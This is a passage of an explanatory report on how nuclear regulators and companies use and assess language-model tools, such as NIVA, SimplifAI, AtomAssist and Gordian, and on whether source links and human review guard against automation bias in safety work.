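*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out the shared views of the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. It sorts uses of AI into four regions by how independently the system acts and how much a failure would matter.

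In region one, the system informs a person's decision and a failure has little or no effect on safety. In region two, a failure has equally little effect, but the system acts with little supervision. Region three covers systems that help people design or maintain safety equipment. People have time to check the output, but an error they miss could seriously affect safety, so the regulators want robust verification of every output. Region four includes control and protection software that may act before anyone can check it.

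These regions classify uses, so one tool can belong to more than one region. Using a search assistant to find an old report is presumably in region one, but copying a design pressure from its answer into a safety calculation is closer to region three. A use can easily cross the boundary without anyone noticing. In the regulators' example, a system analyses maintenance records for the turbine, which is not part of the reactor's safety systems, and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown can trip the reactor, so the reactor's protection systems have to act more often than they should.

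In the paper, the regulators consider it impossible to gain significant assurance of safety from testing alone for most AI systems, and they know of no method for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail. By that standard, even a very high score on a set of generated questions could only be one part of a safety argument. The regulators would rather get assurance from the surrounding system, for instance by having conventional equipment restrict the AI's output to a safe range. That works for a valve position or a pump speed but is much less useful for a paragraph of technical advice, which has no safe range, so most of the assurance has to come from human checking.

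CNSC, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and NRC also expect developers to test a system on data independent of its training data, and they warn that incomplete, biased or inaccurate data can lead to unacceptable consequences. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for ONR, training data should contain the different kinds of case in roughly the proportions found in use, but test data may have other proportions so that it represents the items of concern. A test could then include far more exceptions and unusual plant states than the source documents do. In Lee's study of boiling water reactors, GPT-4o wrote both the training and test pairs from the same mix of sources, so the test data was not independent and did not have different proportions of cases.

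### Binding rules and advice

Most of the binding rules are older than language models. The joint paper's annex lists some of them, including the US licensing regulations in 10 CFR Part 50 and the UK's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, along with regulators' guidance and industry standards such as IEEE 1012, on software verification and validation. In the regulators' example of a control-room assistant, they would expect its operator to find the applicable rules and standards, identify where the AI does not fit them, and deal with the remaining risk. The regulators do not work through these steps for a language model or its training data.

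In October 2024, the NRC completed a review of its regulations and more than 500 Regulatory Guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply but are not themselves binding. According to the NRC, the existing framework is generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. NEI Magazine lists several of these areas. The guides on safety-related software were adequate for AI but might need a supplement. In radiation safety, a language model could keep track of regulations and write reports, but the guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain tasks, however accurate the model is. This restriction reflects underlying NRC requirements.

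British regulation depends less on specific rules. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) explains that an operator must show, in a written safety case, that it has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable. The operator chooses the evidence. ONR and other regulators worked through two possible uses of AI with industry and found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with the existing rules. However, both uses involved image analysis, and the report is not a formal regulatory position. An ONR route map (2026) rates deployment risk by autonomy and the consequences of failure, much as the joint paper does.

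Guidance on machine-written documents still seems to be on the way. A strategy from the Nuclear Institute, the UK's professional body for the sector, proposes that someone issue guidance on using generative AI for technical documentation and to support safety cases. The NRC is working with French and German organisations on a method for evaluating language processing in regulators' own work, such as sorting the written accounts in event reports. This is the international project closest to the subject of question-answer pairs, and the NRC describes its paper as still in preparation. (Since an executive order of September 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website. NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that the two terms refer to the same technologies.)

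The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 technical report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, is advice, as it belongs to a series that presents good practices and experience. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, summarises the report's main themes as human factors, explainable systems and a graded approach based on risk. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has run an exercise similar to the British one, but it dealt with real-time monitoring of plants, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). No regulator appears to have published a limit on the share of wrong answers in a dataset used to train or test a nuclear language model.

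### NIVA

Companies and regulators already use language models. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which became available in August 2026 to US plants that belong to certain industry organisations. One part answers plain-language questions from NRC guides, industry standards and EPRI reports. Another searches operating experience, the industry's records of past events, and lets users ask questions about the results. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for later in 2026. Advising on a fault in a running plant would be a much more serious use than finding a report.

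Atomic Canyon piloted NIVA for six months with companies including Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. The World Nuclear News article on NIVA gives no accuracy figures from the pilot, and its only source on performance is Atomic Canyon. NIVA relies on the search models that Atomic Canyon trained on NRC documents. The article does not mention synthetic question-answer pairs, so it is unknown whether the company used any in training or testing.

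Atomic Canyon says these models find the right record where general AI would only match keywords. The closest thing to an outside test is the Idaho comparison, in which an Atomic Canyon search model did worse than plain word matching. That result is weak evidence against the claim, because the search may not have had access to the document the questions were based on, and the company may have improved its models since. However, no published figures support the claim.

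### The NRC's own assistant

The NRC launched an internal chatbot, SimplifAI, in August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that it runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web. SimplifAI is one of only two deployed systems in *How We Are Using AI*, the NRC's inventory as of January 2026. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, told FedScoop in March that most uses were still pilots. No published description of SimplifAI mentions synthetic question-answer pairs.

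In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, Nakanishi explains how NRC staff use SimplifAI to review requests to raise a reactor's output. Such a review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 technical branches. Staff give SimplifAI a selected collection of documents and choose from prepared prompts. For project managers, it summarises the application and checks whether any required parts are missing. For technical reviewers, the NRC is testing prompts that compare the application with earlier ones and check it against questions the agency has asked other plants.

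One prompt has SimplifAI go beyond search and sort each technical section of an application into one of three bins, with reasons, under the NRC's guidance on graded reviews. The bins presumably affect how closely people review each section. Nakanishi groups this with routine administrative tasks, but a section placed in the wrong bin could get less scrutiny than it needs, and the error would be hard to notice because fewer people would be looking.

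In June 2026, Sall said that AI was shortening the NRC's reviews. The saving is months, according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. The NRC has good records of review times, so an official is in a position to know. But the agency was also introducing graded reviews, which should save time with or without AI. It has published neither a comparison that separates the two effects nor an error rate for SimplifAI. An NRC presentation lists inspections and trials of AI agents among its plans for 2026.

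### NuScale's search tool and a drafting tool

NuScale, which designs small reactors, announced a project in August 2026 with the software company Nuclearn and the contractor NPX. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that Nuclearn's AtomAssist will answer engineers' questions from NuScale's design and licensing documents, with links to the controlled originals. Nuclearn describes its language models as nuclear-specific, but has not publicly disclosed how it trained them or whether it used generated question-answer pairs.

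The only published result is that a proof of concept cut the time for finding information by "up to 80%", a best-case figure supplied by the partners. It also measures speed, and the source links protect engineers only if they take the time to read them. If a search used to take ten minutes and now takes two, but reading the cited page takes another five, the saving falls to 30%. The magazine describes the platform as grounded in documents to prevent hallucinations. Grounding reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. The Idaho model invented a "Minor Stationary Leak" even though it had been given a retrieved passage.

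A more informative failure has been disclosed in Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar that drafts licensing documents. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Gordian converted a US Department of Energy safety analysis into 208 pages in the format of an NRC application in one day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*, a department spokesperson told the society that the tool needed to get better at telling a safety limit from an operating range. A plant normally runs within its operating range and must not cross a safety limit, so a draft that confuses the two can be dangerous even if every number is correct.

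The spokesperson also cited as a strength that Gordian found missing and inconsistent information in the source documents, but gave no error count for either point. In the slides of NRC's *AI For Permitting*, Idaho National Laboratory recommends a strict method for verifying and validating AI-generated results in regulatory work, including a measured error rate and experts asking the kinds of questions a regulator would.

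### Are source links and human review enough?

Developers of the search tools, and the NRC, rely on the same two safeguards: answers that users can trace to a document, and a qualified person who makes the decision. There is a good case for this, because a search tool's output has no effect until someone acts on it, and the joint paper's scheme allows the most flexibility for that use. A link lets an engineer check an answer in minutes against a document that the plant already trusts. People also miss things when they search by keyword, so it is fair to compare the tool with an engineer who may never have found the right page. If a person checks every answer that matters, the quality of the model's training pairs is less important.

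The objection is that people stop checking. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, reviews the evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for information oneself. It leads people to accept wrong advice despite evidence against it and to overlook problems that the system did not flag. CNSC, ONR and NRC also warn that someone who trusts an AI system completely is no longer an effective backup to it.

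Most of the experiments come from medicine. Jabbour and colleagues, whose study Stein cites, gave clinicians in 13 US states written cases to diagnose with help from an AI model. Accurate advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3. When explanations accompanied the biased advice, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice alone.

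These figures also support the other side to some extent. If a share b of the advice is bad and good advice adds g points, the average change in accuracy is

(1 − b)g − 11.3b,

which is positive as long as b is less than g / (g + 11.3). That threshold is 20% for a gain of 2.9 points and 28% for a gain of 4.4. A tool that gave bad advice in one case in 20 would therefore help on average, assuming that people responded to each piece of advice as they did in the experiment. But an average gain is little comfort if the one bad answer is a safety limit. People may also become less watchful with a tool that is usually right.

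Stein calls this learned carelessness. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who opens every source and recognises nine errors in ten lets 5 wrong answers through. If the same reviewer comes to trust the tool after a year of good answers and opens only one source in five, about 41 get through, even though the tool's accuracy has not changed.

Expertise and good intentions do not seem to prevent the problem. In flight simulator experiments by Mosier and colleagues, pilots shut down an engine based on a false automated alert after telling the researchers that they would not. Skitka and colleagues found that teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had missed. Feeling personally accountable reduced both kinds of error, but merely following a procedure did not give the same protection.

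Licensing engineers work differently from pilots and clinicians, and Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear reviews. Nuclear reviews take months, pass through several layers of staff and require written reasons, which should help. Stein still expects slower versions of the same problem, in which reviewers get used to a reliable tool, lose practice at working without it, and assume that a colleague has checked. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it at a nuclear regulator or plant.

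Source links should work better against false statements than the explanations in the medical study, provided that someone follows them, because a link leads to an independent document while an explanation comes from the same system as the advice. For example, an Idaho model wrongly cited a table for Farley's design pressure, and anyone who opened that table would have found the problem.

Links are much less help in catching omissions. The 102% power figure that Mapes and colleagues traced was apparently missing from the technical specifications the plant had cited. A tool that retrieved only the specifications could give an accurate summary with a working link, and an engineer who followed the link would find nothing wrong. The engineer would have to know about the figure already or search independently to notice that it was missing.

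Stein's recommendations address this weakness. For conclusions that matter to safety, a qualified reviewer should form a view before seeing the AI's. Staff should do some reviews without AI to keep up their skills, and a named person should answer for each judgement. Organisations should also occasionally insert known errors into the AI's output and count how many the reviewers catch. They would then have a measured detection rate for human review instead of assuming that it works. None of the published accounts of NIVA, SimplifAI or AtomAssist includes such a rate.

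Boring and colleagues point to the opposite risk, that visible failures could make users distrust these systems for years and give up useful ones. The same measurements would also reduce this risk, since people who know how often a tool is wrong have less reason to believe everything it produces or to ignore it. Independent review takes time, so Stein would reserve it for findings where an undetected error would be serious. The NRC's sorting prompt may be a borderline case. It gives a reviewer the bin and the reasons for it at the same time, and Nakanishi does not report whether anyone sorts the sections by hand first.
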